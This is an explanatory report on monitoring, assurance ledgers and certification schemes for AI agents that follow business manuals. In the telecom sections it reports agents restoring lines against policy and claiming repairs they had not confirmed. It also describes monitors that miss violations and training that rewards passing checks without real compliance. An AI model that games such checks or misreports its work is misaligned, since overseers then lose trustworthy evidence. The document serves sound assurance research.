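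The system then tests each rule on a passage that should violate it, and repairs the rule if it doesn't flag the passage. A rule that flags far too much would pass this test, so the test would catch more errors if it also included an acceptable passage for each rule.

Malik and colleagues also note that the rules don't share a record of the contract's parties, obligations and durations. One answer could therefore be based on a three-year term and another on an indefinite term, and each rule would still process its own answer correctly.

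### Choosing runs for people to read

Few companies can pay people to read every trace, but they can train a program to pick out suspicious ones. Huang trained a simple monitor of this kind on the 456 telecom runs mentioned earlier, using the benchmark's pass-or-fail results as labels. The monitor calculates a score from the events so far, including the last six steps, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In one run, it raised the alarm at step 4 of 107, and the agent never fixed the customer's fault.

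The monitor flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark scored as failures, and 22 of the 225 that it scored as successes. But it missed all 30 runs in which the agent restored a phone line after reading that the customer's contract had ended, which the policy forbids. People who reviewed only the 183 flagged runs would have found none of these violations.

When Huang trained the monitor on violations of this rule instead, it flagged 22 of the 30 runs that broke the rule and 42 that didn't. A short program can check the same rule exactly. Learned monitors are therefore most useful as early warnings, or for problems that nobody can define precisely enough for a program to check.

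Reading only the flagged runs doesn't show how many violations the monitor missed. In an invented example, a monitor flags 100 of a company's 1,000 purchases, and people find violations in 20 of them. They also read a random sample of 299 of the other 900 and find none. By the formula for failure-free tests, at most about 1% of the 900, or 9 purchases, contain a violation (at 95% confidence). If the readers made no mistakes, the company can claim that at most 29 of the 1,000 purchases broke a rule. Without the random sample, it could claim only that at most 920 did.

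### Training an agent on its own tests

AgentLTL, the system by Elkoussy and Perez, uses one set of formal checks to measure an agent, block its calls and train it. Each check $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the score of a run is the weighted share of checks that it passes:

$$C(\tau) = 1-\frac{\sum_{i \text{ violated}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An agent can score 0.9 after breaking one unimportant rule or the only rule that matters, so the score is useful for comparing agents but doesn't establish compliance.

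Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve procedures with loops, branches and steps that had to be done in a set order. The models' tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as tool_a, so knowledge of the world wouldn't help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of steps. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher average score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 against 0.735) but got only 43.3% of the answers right.

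They then used the checks to block calls. In the milder version, the agent received a warning but could still make the blocked call by repeating it. This raised the average score of five models and lowered that of two. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0.789 to 0.961, while Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.874 to 0.829. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations. Three models scored lower under this version than with no blocking, because they had no chance to recover.

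Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the score as half of the reward. The other half depended on the answer and on similarity to a correct trace. They then tested the model on 39 tasks from two procedures left out of training. It answered 18 correctly, compared with 3 before training, and its average score rose from 0.628 to 0.803. On 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names, it improved from 9 correct answers to 24. The samples are small and come from one small model in an artificial setting, but the results suggest that it learned more than the procedures it had practised.

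A check remains exact after an agent is trained on it, but a pass may then give the company less evidence about what the check omits. A check might require the agent to look up the stock before assigning a picker, but ignore which item it looks up. An agent that wasn't trained on the check probably looks up the right item, because it is following the manual. An agent trained on the check gets the same reward if it looks up keyboards before sending someone for a monitor.

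One of AgentLTL's own checks has a similar gap. It requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result, so a refusal passes because it contains none of these. Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer questions about software only from retrieved evidence or else refuse. For Gemma-4-31B, this raised the share of correct answers that passed the check from 0% to 3.4%. Among incorrect answers, which include refusals, the share that passed rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. The experiment changed the prompt and did not train the model, but training with this check as the only reward would encourage the same refusals.

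A company that trains its agent this way should therefore keep some rules out of the reward and test them separately. Elkoussy and Perez held back procedures and tool names but scored the held-back tasks with the same kinds of checks used in training, so their results don't show whether the model became better or worse at following requirements the reward didn't cover.

### Huang's ledger

By this point, a company may have proofs, test scores, alarms and human verdicts, all for different parts of the manual. Huang proposes an assurance ledger to keep track of them. Each entry names a deployment, a requirement, the condition under which the requirement applies, and the kind of claim that the company needs. There are three kinds:

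- An exact claim states that no run of the deployment breaks the requirement, under stated assumptions.
- A suite claim states that the requirement applied in at least $k$ runs of a named test suite and that no run in the suite broke it.
- A risk bound states that $\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon$, at confidence $1-\delta$, for a named distribution of tasks.

Other statistics, such as a monitor's detection rate, go into the ledger as descriptions and can't establish any of these claims.

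An entry is "established" if the company has the right kind of evidence for the right deployment and the evidence's assumptions have support. It is "addressed but not established" if an available method could supply that evidence, but the evidence is missing, depends on an unresolved assumption, or contains a violation. It is "unaddressed" if no available method could supply the evidence.

For Maya's company, the rule about consulting the portal might be an established exact claim because of the gate. Suppose the company also wants to show that the agent misleads employees in at most 1% of purchases, and reviewers have found no misleading messages in 50 random purchases. This bounds the rate at only 5.8%, so the entry is addressed but not established. The ban on letting an employee's seniority influence the choice of supplier would be unaddressed, because Huang's logic describes only one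 run at a time.

An entry can also be unaddressed because the records lack a necessary fact. Huang proves that if two runs produce the same records but only one breaks a requirement, no checker that uses only those records can be right about both. For example, a trace is enough to check the rule "Never restore a line after reading that its contract has ended", but not "Never restore a line whose contract has ended", because the customer database could be wrong.

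### What 456 telecom runs established

Huang tried out the ledger on published runs from τ²-bench, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled telecom support and GPT-4.1 played the customer. The reference rules were 20 requirements from the support policy and the troubleshooting guide, two of which needed repair after a human audit. Huang applied four methods to the same runs:

| Method | Runs it flagged | Flagged so far by any method | Flagged by this method alone |
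|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Learned monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

In one run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended on 31 January 2025, restored the line anyway, and handed the customer over to a human. The benchmark scored this run as a success because its scoring required only the handover. The rule against restoring a line after its contract has ended applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30 of them, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

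The rule checker found all 30 but missed a different sort of mistake. In another run, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB and told her she had plenty of data left. It checked again, got the same figure, and sold her another gigabyte for $2. The policy required the agent to check usage before selling data. No run broke this rule, but in this one the agent ignored what it had read.

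The support check is meant for such cases. It tests whether the agent had a reason for each action, and whether every fact behind that reason still holds according to what the agent has read. Huang used a simplified version with two tests. An agent may sell extra data only after reading that the allowance has run out, and may tell a customer that a fault is fixed only if a diagnostic has come back healthy since the agent's last change. In 5 runs, the agent sold data without having read that the allowance had run out, and in another 112 it claimed a repair that it hadn't confirmed. The benchmark had scored 71 of these 117 runs as successes.

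The four methods leave 49 runs unflagged, but that doesn't show that those runs were compliant, because each method finds only the failures it is designed to detect. Huang left one formatting rule out of the flagged totals, a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The agent broke this rule in 452 of the 456 runs, so even if all four remaining runs are among the 49, at least 45 of the unflagged runs broke a written rule. Few companies would care much about this rule, but the unflagged runs could contain more serious faults that the four methods also miss, such as true statements chosen to mislead the customer.

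Some of the flagged runs may also be less serious than they seem, because four of the 20 rules depend on information about the customer's fault that the benchmark gave the assessor but not the agent. The agent may have broken these rules without being able to know that they applied.

The main entries in the resulting ledger are:

| Requirement | Deployment | Kind of claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
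| Seven rules, including identifying the customer before changing an account | without gate | suite | established |
| The other 13 rules | without gate | suite | addressed but not established, with at least one violation each |
| Every checked action has support | without gate | suite | addressed but not established, with failures in 117 runs |
| No restoration after reading that the contract has ended | with gate | exact | established, under assumptions about the gate |
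| The other 19 rules | with gate | suite | addressed but not established, because nobody has run the tests |
| A low risk of breaking any of the rules | either | risk bound | unaddressed |
| No restoration if the contract has really ended | either | exact | unaddressed |

Huang set $k$ to 1 for the suite claims, so one relevant run without a violation would have been enough to support a claim. In practice, each of the seven rules applied in at least 83 runs, but the claims cover only these recorded runs.

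The study is a single-author preprint, and its counts depend on Huang's simplified versions of the methods, so they are not good evidence of how well more developed monitors or support checkers work. A model rather than a person audited the two support tests. A second program for the 20 rules agreed with the first on all 9,120 verdicts, but it followed the same reading of the rules. The agent's model dates from early 2025, and newer agents may break fewer rules. The case for keeping the entries separate doesn't depend on any of these counts.

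### Which results can be added

Huang replayed the recorded restoration calls through a gate, which refused all 30 forbidden ones. This result and the seven unbroken rules don't together show that the agent with the gate follows eight rules. The evidence for the seven comes from runs without a gate, in which the forbidden restorations went through. With a gate, the agent would have received a refusal and then done something else. It might have broken one of the seven rules or told the customer that the line was working. The replay can't show what the agent would have done, because the recorded agent never received a refusal.

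In the AgentLTL experiments, blocking some calls lowered two models' scores across all the checks, so adding a gate can change how a system performs. Huang therefore treats the system with the gate as a different deployment, and the ledger has no rule for transferring results between deployments. Rerunning the 114 tasks with the gate in place would solve this, though it takes extra work.

Results for the same deployment can be added if they are of compatible kinds. Suppose a gate enforces the portal rule exactly for the purchasing agent, and reviewers find no misleading messages in 299 random purchases made by this agent behind the gate. The review bounds the risk of misleading messages at 1%. If the gate's assumptions hold, the portal rule adds no risk, so the risk of breaking either requirement is also at most 1%.

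Suppose the agent has also passed 50 written tests on adding a "signature required" tag to expensive hardware. This result can't go into the sum, because nobody has shown that the 50 tests resemble real purchases. The company can report it beside the 1%, but it can't claim a 1% risk for all three requirements. Some estimates of rare failures can't go into the sum either, because they give only a lower bound on the risk.

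A bound on failed outcomes is just as easy to misuse, because it doesn't limit violations in runs scored as successes, such as the 22 forbidden restorations. In Huang's extreme case, a scorer that passes every run gives a failure rate of zero even if every run breaks the policy. Improving the agent's score, or training a better monitor to predict it, would not fix this. The company could directly measure how often successful runs break the policy by having people or a rule checker examine a random sample of them.

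### Evidence that shares an assumption

The ledger continues a practice engineers in other industries have used for decades. Assurance cases about safety, known as safety cases, are common in rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine and defence, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Engineers often draw them as diagrams that connect claims to evidence, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation. Huang argues that with such diagrams, the analyst has to notice when a piece of evidence concerns the wrong system or the wrong set of tests, whereas the ledger's rules would catch these errors.

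AI developers and regulators are now considering safety cases for the most advanced models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main claim is often a yes-or-no statement, such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable risk", which the evidence often can't fully support. Someone then has to decide how much confidence the evidence justifies. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) bases this judgment on the logic of the argument, its probability, the objections to it, and the risks that remain.

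Intuitively, two different kinds of evidence should give more confidence than one. British regulators accepted an argument with two such "legs" for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much confidence a second leg can add.

They began with a single leg based on testing. Suppose that the tests leave a doubt of $\alpha$ about the claim if their assumptions hold, for example that the test cases resemble real use. Let $p$ be the probability that those assumptions are false. If a false assumption makes the evidence worthless, the total doubt is at most

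$$\alpha(1-p)+p$$

With $\alpha$ and $p$ both at 1%, the doubt is about 2%, twice the figure from the test result alone. More testing reduces $\alpha$ but not $p$, so the guaranteed doubt never falls below 1%.

A second leg helps if its assumptions can hold when those of the first leg fail. Take a proof that a program matches its formal specification. The proof is certain if the specification is right, so its only doubt is whether the specification is wrong. For both legs together, the doubt is at most

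$$\alpha\,\Pr(\text{only the proof's assumption is false})+\Pr(\text{both assumptions are false})$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. The tests alone give 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. If the two assumptions are independent, both legs together give 98.1%. But if the assumptions are always true or false together, the formula gives only 90%, the same as the proof alone.

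Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions are ever independent. If engineers discover their tests didn't resemble real use, they have reason to suspect they also misunderstood the system when they wrote its specification. In practice, nobody can measure the probabilities in these formulas well, so the formulas are more useful for finding shared assumptions than for calculating a number for a certificate.

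The two legs of the argument for the purchasing agent could easily rest on the same assumption. Suppose an engineer takes "out of stock" to mean too few units for the order, and uses that definition both in the gate and to grade 10,000 test runs. If the company meant an empty shelf, the proof about the gate and the clean test results are both wrong, even though they look like different kinds of evidence.

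Huang's monitor and the benchmark's scoring similarly share labels. Both flagged the same 161 runs, compared with about 93 expected if they were independent. This agreement isn't confirmation, because the monitor learned from the scoring. The rule checker and the scoring agreed on 178 failures, close to the 171 expected by chance, so they seem to measure mostly different things.

Adding a second line of evidence to a safety argument can reduce confidence in its claim. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an expert whose doubts about a specification are linked to doubts about the method of judging test results. In one example, the expert started with 80.0% confidence that a system would fail less than once in 1,000 uses. Running 10,006 tests without a failure raised this to 99.96%, but adding a successful proof lowered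 it to 96.7%. The model includes the cautious assumption that a proof is more likely to succeed if the specification is wrong, so the successful proof raised the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

Littlewood and Wright say that some of the numbers behind this example seem unlikely for real experts. In another example, which they consider more plausible, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. So a second leg can help a great deal even when its assumptions overlap with the first leg's, but we can't assume that it does without examining the overlap.

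The company can reduce the overlap by having someone who has never seen the formal rules compare a random sample of finished purchases with the manual itself. If the gate allows an order for five monitors while three are on the shelf, this reviewer might object, but tests graded by the engineer's own rule would pass it. For the same reason, the reviewer shouldn't learn the manual from the engineer who wrote the rule.

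## What existing certificates and audits attest

Suppose a supplier offers Maya Torres's company a purchasing agent with a certificate. Premise 5 holds only if the company uses the same system the assessors examined and someone is accountable for the claim. The company therefore needs to know what the assessors examined, who they were, what evidence they used, how long the result is valid, and which changes would invalidate it.

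Existing certificates and audits attest to widely different things. The current schemes include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI; recent laws in Illinois, California and the EU; and AIUC-1, a private standard for agents. Two researchers also proposed a "trust certificate" in June 2026. Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, is a useful comparison. None of these was designed to certify that an agent follows a customer's own manual.

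| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | How long the result lasts | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | an organisation's procedures for managing AI | an accredited certification body | normally three years, with yearly checks | expiry, or major changes to the organisation or its procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | a large AI developer's safety procedures | an independent auditor | one year | the next annual audit |
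| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | internal controls needed to comply with state law | a registered auditor | no general period | whatever the underlying law requires |
| EU AI Act | a high-risk system's documentation and its provider's quality procedures | usually the provider | no fixed period, or up to four or five years for an outside body's certificate | a substantial modification |
| AIUC-1 | an agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an audit firm | one year | quarterly tests and an annual audit |
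| Trust certificate (proposed) | one version of an agent | automatic tests and a model judge | until a set expiry date | any change to the code, model or rule base |
| Common Criteria | one version of a product, against stated security claims | a licensed laboratory and a national body | usually five years | a major change to the product |

### Audits of procedures

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The certification body reads documents, interviews staff and checks samples of records such as risk assessments. It might confirm that the supplier of the purchasing agent has a procedure for recording and correcting errors, and that staff follow it. The supplier could still be certified if the agent skipped the inventory check in one purchase out of ten, as long as staff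 had recorded the fault and were working on it. The supplier could also replace the model and keep the certificate, if it followed its own procedure for changes. The certificate is some evidence that the supplier will manage changes carefully, but very little evidence about what the agent does.

Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also concerns procedures. Its audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with this and related duties. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois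 is the first state to require such audits.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the developer's internal controls and any material deviations from the law, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

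Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a possible move from disclosure to third-party verification. This is fair, because the developer must comply with its framework and an auditor can check whether it does. But the developer writes the framework and sets its own risk thresholds. The law lists the topics the framework must cover without defining how much risk is too much, so a developer with an undemanding framework would find it easier to pass an audit.

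The audit isn't tied to a particular model either. A developer could release a new model a month after one audit and use it for 11 months before the next. The developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework sets out how it decides when a modification is substantial.

A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law does not require developers to hire one.

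An earlier version of the law would have given certificates much more legal weight. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let private bodies designated by the Attorney General certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The enacted law has no such presumption and makes an audit performed to an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

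The legislature also changed what auditors assess. In an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, a covered audit verified whether the AI system or model itself complied with state law. In the enacted version, the auditor assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance. Under this definition, an auditor could examine a gate if state law required one, but a company could also pass an audit without anyone testing its agent. The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes independent assessments of AI systems and models, which could lead readers to expect more than the enacted definition requires.

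The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct covered audits from January 2029. Auditors may not assess controls that they materially designed or operated, and they must keep their evidence for at least ten years. Their reports must state the scope of the audit, any matters within it that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence they received. For example, a report would have to disclose that the portal's records for Tuesday afternoon were missing if that gap was material. Licensed accountants can meet several of these requirements by following their own professional standards instead.

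### The EU's assessment of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act comes closer to certifying a product. Before a provider sells a high-risk AI system, it must carry out a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not the rules in the customer's manual.

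For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality procedures and technical documentation, and whether it developed the system as documented. Assessment by a "notified body", an outside assessor approved by a national authority, is mainly for biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. Providers of biometric systems can avoid it only by fully applying certain standards or common specifications. For AI in other products, the rules for that product determine whether an outside body takes part. A CE mark on a recruitment agent therefore usually means that the provider has judged its own system and accepted legal responsibility for the judgement.

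If a provider follows a harmonised standard, a European standard written to support the law, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only to standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create it by itself. The presumption also adds no evidence about how the system behaves. A provider could benefit from it even if the standard's tests covered only final states and so missed faults like the one in Trace B.

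A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. In simplified form, the Act's definition is

$$\text{substantial} \iff \text{unplanned} \land (\text{compliance affected} \lor \text{purpose changed})$$

where "unplanned" means that the original assessment did not foresee the change. If the provider turns a recruitment agent into one that also recommends dismissals, the purpose has changed. If it replaces the language model, the purpose stays the same, and it has to find out whether the new model affects compliance. It will usually have to run many of the original tests again just to decide whether the law requires a new assessment.

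The exception for planned changes makes sense for a change like a scheduled threshold adjustment, because the provider can test its effects beforehand, but it is harder to justify for a model that doesn't exist yet.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A certificate for agents

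The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. It contains more than 50 safeguards in six areas, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the standard's consortium. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributes to the standard, says certification depends on quarterly adversarial testing and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls.

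These tests cover what an agent does, which most of the other schemes don't require anyone to test. The Cloud Security Alliance lists hallucinations, malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs among the risks tested. Such faults matter to almost any buyer. But Trace B contains only two ordinary, permitted calls, and a tester who didn't know the procurement manual would have no reason to object to their order.

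AIUC also helps the company close gaps, including those in its policies and technical controls, before running the technical tests. An assessor then independently evaluates the evidence in a certification audit. This audit is a meaningful safeguard if the audit firm can question AIUC's choice of tests and rerun some of them, but a much weaker one if the firm only confirms that AIUC ran them.

Quarterly testing handles model changes better than a yearly audit does. But if the supplier replaced the model the day after a test, the new version could run for about three months before the next scheduled test. A buyer should check whether its contract or the scheme requires an earlier retest.

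### A certificate tied to one version

The trust certificate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) is meant to end as soon as the agent changes. Certification starts with an "operational envelope", the conditions under which an agent may work. The envelope lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. For Maya's agent, the actions would include checking the inventory and creating a purchase order, and the properties might include "never create an order before consulting the portal".

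The tests come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and measures of performance. For each regulation, the proposed algorithm produces at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If a rule has a numerical threshold, the algorithm adds cases just above and just below it. It also generates tests of business calculations and, for each permitted action, tests of whether the agent resists manipulation.

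A model judge grades the results. An agent that passes at least 95% of the tests is approved, and one that passes between 80% and 95% needs human approval before deployment. The certificate contains the envelope, tests, results, verdict and date. A cryptographic signature ties it to particular versions of the agent's code, model and ontology, and changing any of them invalidates the certificate.

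Tuan and Sanyal evaluated how well this approach generates tests. They compiled 125 requirements from laws and official guidance for fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write 60 suites of 30 tests each, giving it different amounts of information. To see whether the tests revealed faults, they planted 25 in agents' instructions, such as a wrong solvency threshold.

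| Information given to the model that wrote the tests | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Also a set of user types and test categories | 33% | 53% |
| Role and industry, plus text passages from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Role and industry, plus the structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology had clearly higher coverage than the second method, but its lead over the other two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in fault detection were not significant either. For Vietnamese banking, tests based on text passages covered 57% of the requirements, while those based on the structured ontology covered 49% and missed requirements on verifying customers' identities and on lending limits.

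The proposal requires a certificate's tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable requirements, but the best average was 48%. Some of the shortfall comes from the experiment's design. The researchers withheld 30% of the ontology's regulatory rules from the model. Each suite also had only 30 tests for 25 requirements, while the algorithm calls for at least two tests per regulation plus tests of other types. Larger suites would probably cover more, but the experiment gives no direct evidence that they would reach 95%. Approval also requires a 95% pass rate, which no agent in the pilot reached.

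The evidence is also less independent than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests and judged them, although two other models wrote tests in a later comparison. One person designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company developing the system. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all of this and also say that the test runner and the component that blocks uncertified agents are proposed designs.

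Even a working version would leave out much of what a buyer might expect. An agent could be approved even if all its failures involved the one rule it must never break under the envelope. A company could prevent this by requiring zero failures on such rules. The pass rate also doesn't bound the risk in the agent's daily work, since the tests needn't resemble that work.

The rules can also be wrong. One example in the paper requires the agent to eventually file a report for every transaction above $10,000. The actual US rule concerns cash transactions and sets a deadline. The formula would require a report for a $12,000 bank transfer, but a late report on a cash deposit would not violate it, because "eventually" has no time limit.

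Finally, the signature covers only what the certificate's designers include. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches against a UN sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The signature would still be valid if, after certification, someone introduced such an error into a conversion rule stored outside the signed code, or if a supplier changed a hosted model without changing its version number.

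### Common Criteria and the argument over narrow certificates

Common Criteria certificates have explicit limits. The developer of a product, such as a firewall or an operating system, writes a security target, a document that identifies the exact version and configuration, the threats considered, the protections claimed, and the assumptions about how customers will use the product. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national body certifies the result. If the product changes, the developer submits an analysis of the effects. The national body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

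In 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4, the fourth of seven levels. The levels describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product's claims, so a product can reach a high level with modest claims. The evaluation assumed a well-managed, non-hostile group of users. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected that the certificate therefore offered little assurance for a computer connected to the internet. The assumption was public, but a customer who saw only "EAL4 certified" wouldn't have known about it.

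Buyers of AI agents could make the same mistake. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British certification company BSI, says the certificate helps organisations show that their agents are safe, secure and reliable enough for real-world use. What counts as "reliable enough" depends on the customer's work, and a purchasing manager might reasonably take it to include following the purchasing manual. California's legislature seems to have expected this kind of confusion, since one of its two laws says it isn't a state endorsement of AI systems and the other says the same about auditors.

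Supporters of certification can reply that buyers will make decisions about agents anyway. Resilient Cyber argues that organisations without a standard improvise, usually poorly. An independent certificate also identifies someone who can be held responsible. In Illinois the lead auditor signs the report, and in California an auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, and with it the right to sell audits. This matters to buyers who are liable for an agent's mistakes. In the Vietnamese case, the law made the bank responsible for missed sanctions matches, even if the vendor's software caused them.

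Narrow certificates are also useful in contracts and insurance, where a promise that the agent is trustworthy would be little help. A buyer can make payment depend on a specific claim, such as "every order passes through this gate", and check later whether it was true. An insurer can exclude losses that occur after an unapproved change.

Both sides have a good case, but how good depends on the certificate. The objection that people read too much into certificates is strong against a logo or a single pass mark, and much weaker if the limits appear on the same page as the claim. The objection about updates is harder to answer, because a certificate can describe one version perfectly and still be useless to a company whose supplier has already withdrawn that version.

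### What to reassess after a change

Ending the whole certificate after every change is safe but expensive. It can also be wasteful, because different claims depend on different parts of the deployment. The company can sometimes make the same claim about the changed deployment without running new tests:

| Change | Proof about the portal gate | Result on a fixed test suite | Review of sampled purchases |
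|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | still applies | rerun the suite | take a new sample |
| The agent gets a tool that can amend orders | check that the gate controls the tool | rerun the suite | take a new sample |
| The company clarifies another rule in the manual | still applies | rerun the suite | take a new sample |
| An engineer edits the gate's program | prove it again | rerun the suite | take a new sample |
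| A new office sends different requests | still applies | still applies to the same tests | take a new sample |

The entries in the second column assume that the gate's records and its control over orders haven't changed. The case in the last row is easy to miss because nobody has altered the software. A cryptographic signature would still be valid, but last quarter's sample would no longer represent the agent's work.

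Sampling again takes the most time. At five minutes each, reviewing the 299 purchases needed for a 1% risk bound takes about 25 hours. That is manageable once a quarter, but if the supplier updates the model every week, the company might never collect enough purchases from one version before the next one arrives. The company could require the supplier to keep each version available for at least three months and give notice before replacing it. Until the new sample is ready, the company should make only the claims that don't depend on it.

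A certificate for the purchasing agent can include its assumptions and exclusions, following Common Criteria practice. The sample certificate below uses the three kinds of claim from Huang's ledger. All its names and figures are invented.

| Item | Specimen certificate |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Purchasing agent 3.2, with the model, prompt, manual, tools, permissions and gate versions listed in the attached record |
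| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027. The supplier has confirmed in writing that it did not change the model during this period. |
| Claim 1, exact | The agent cannot create a purchase order unless the legacy portal has already returned a result for the same item during that purchase. |
| Evidence and assumptions for claim 1 | A checked proof of the gate's program, and a comparison of all 12,412 orders with the gate's log. The claim assumes that the agent can create or amend orders only through the gate, and that the portal's results are authentic. |
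| Claim 2, suite | The agent added the "signature required" tag in all 50 runs of test suite 4 in which the manual required it. This claim covers only those runs. |
| Claim 3, risk bound | At most 1% of the agent's purchases in this period included a misleading message to an employee, at 95% confidence. |
| Evidence and assumptions for claim 3 | Two people separately reviewed 299 randomly chosen purchases with complete records and found no misleading message. They would have counted an undecided case as a violation. The claim assumes that they did not overlook any misleading messages in the sample. |
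| Interpretation | A message is misleading if a reasonable employee would draw a false conclusion from it that could affect the purchase. The head of purchasing approved this definition. |
| Not assessed | All other rules in the manual, including the rule that an item must be out of stock and the ban on considering an employee's seniority |
| After a change | Claim 1 does not extend to a deployment with a different gate, portal or set of ordering tools until an assessor has checked it again. Claims 2 and 3 do not extend to any other version of the agent, and claim 3 does not extend to later purchases. |
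| Responsibility | The lead assessor, who has no financial interest in the supplier and did not help build the agent or the gate, signs this certificate, investigates reported errors and withdraws any claim that proves false. |
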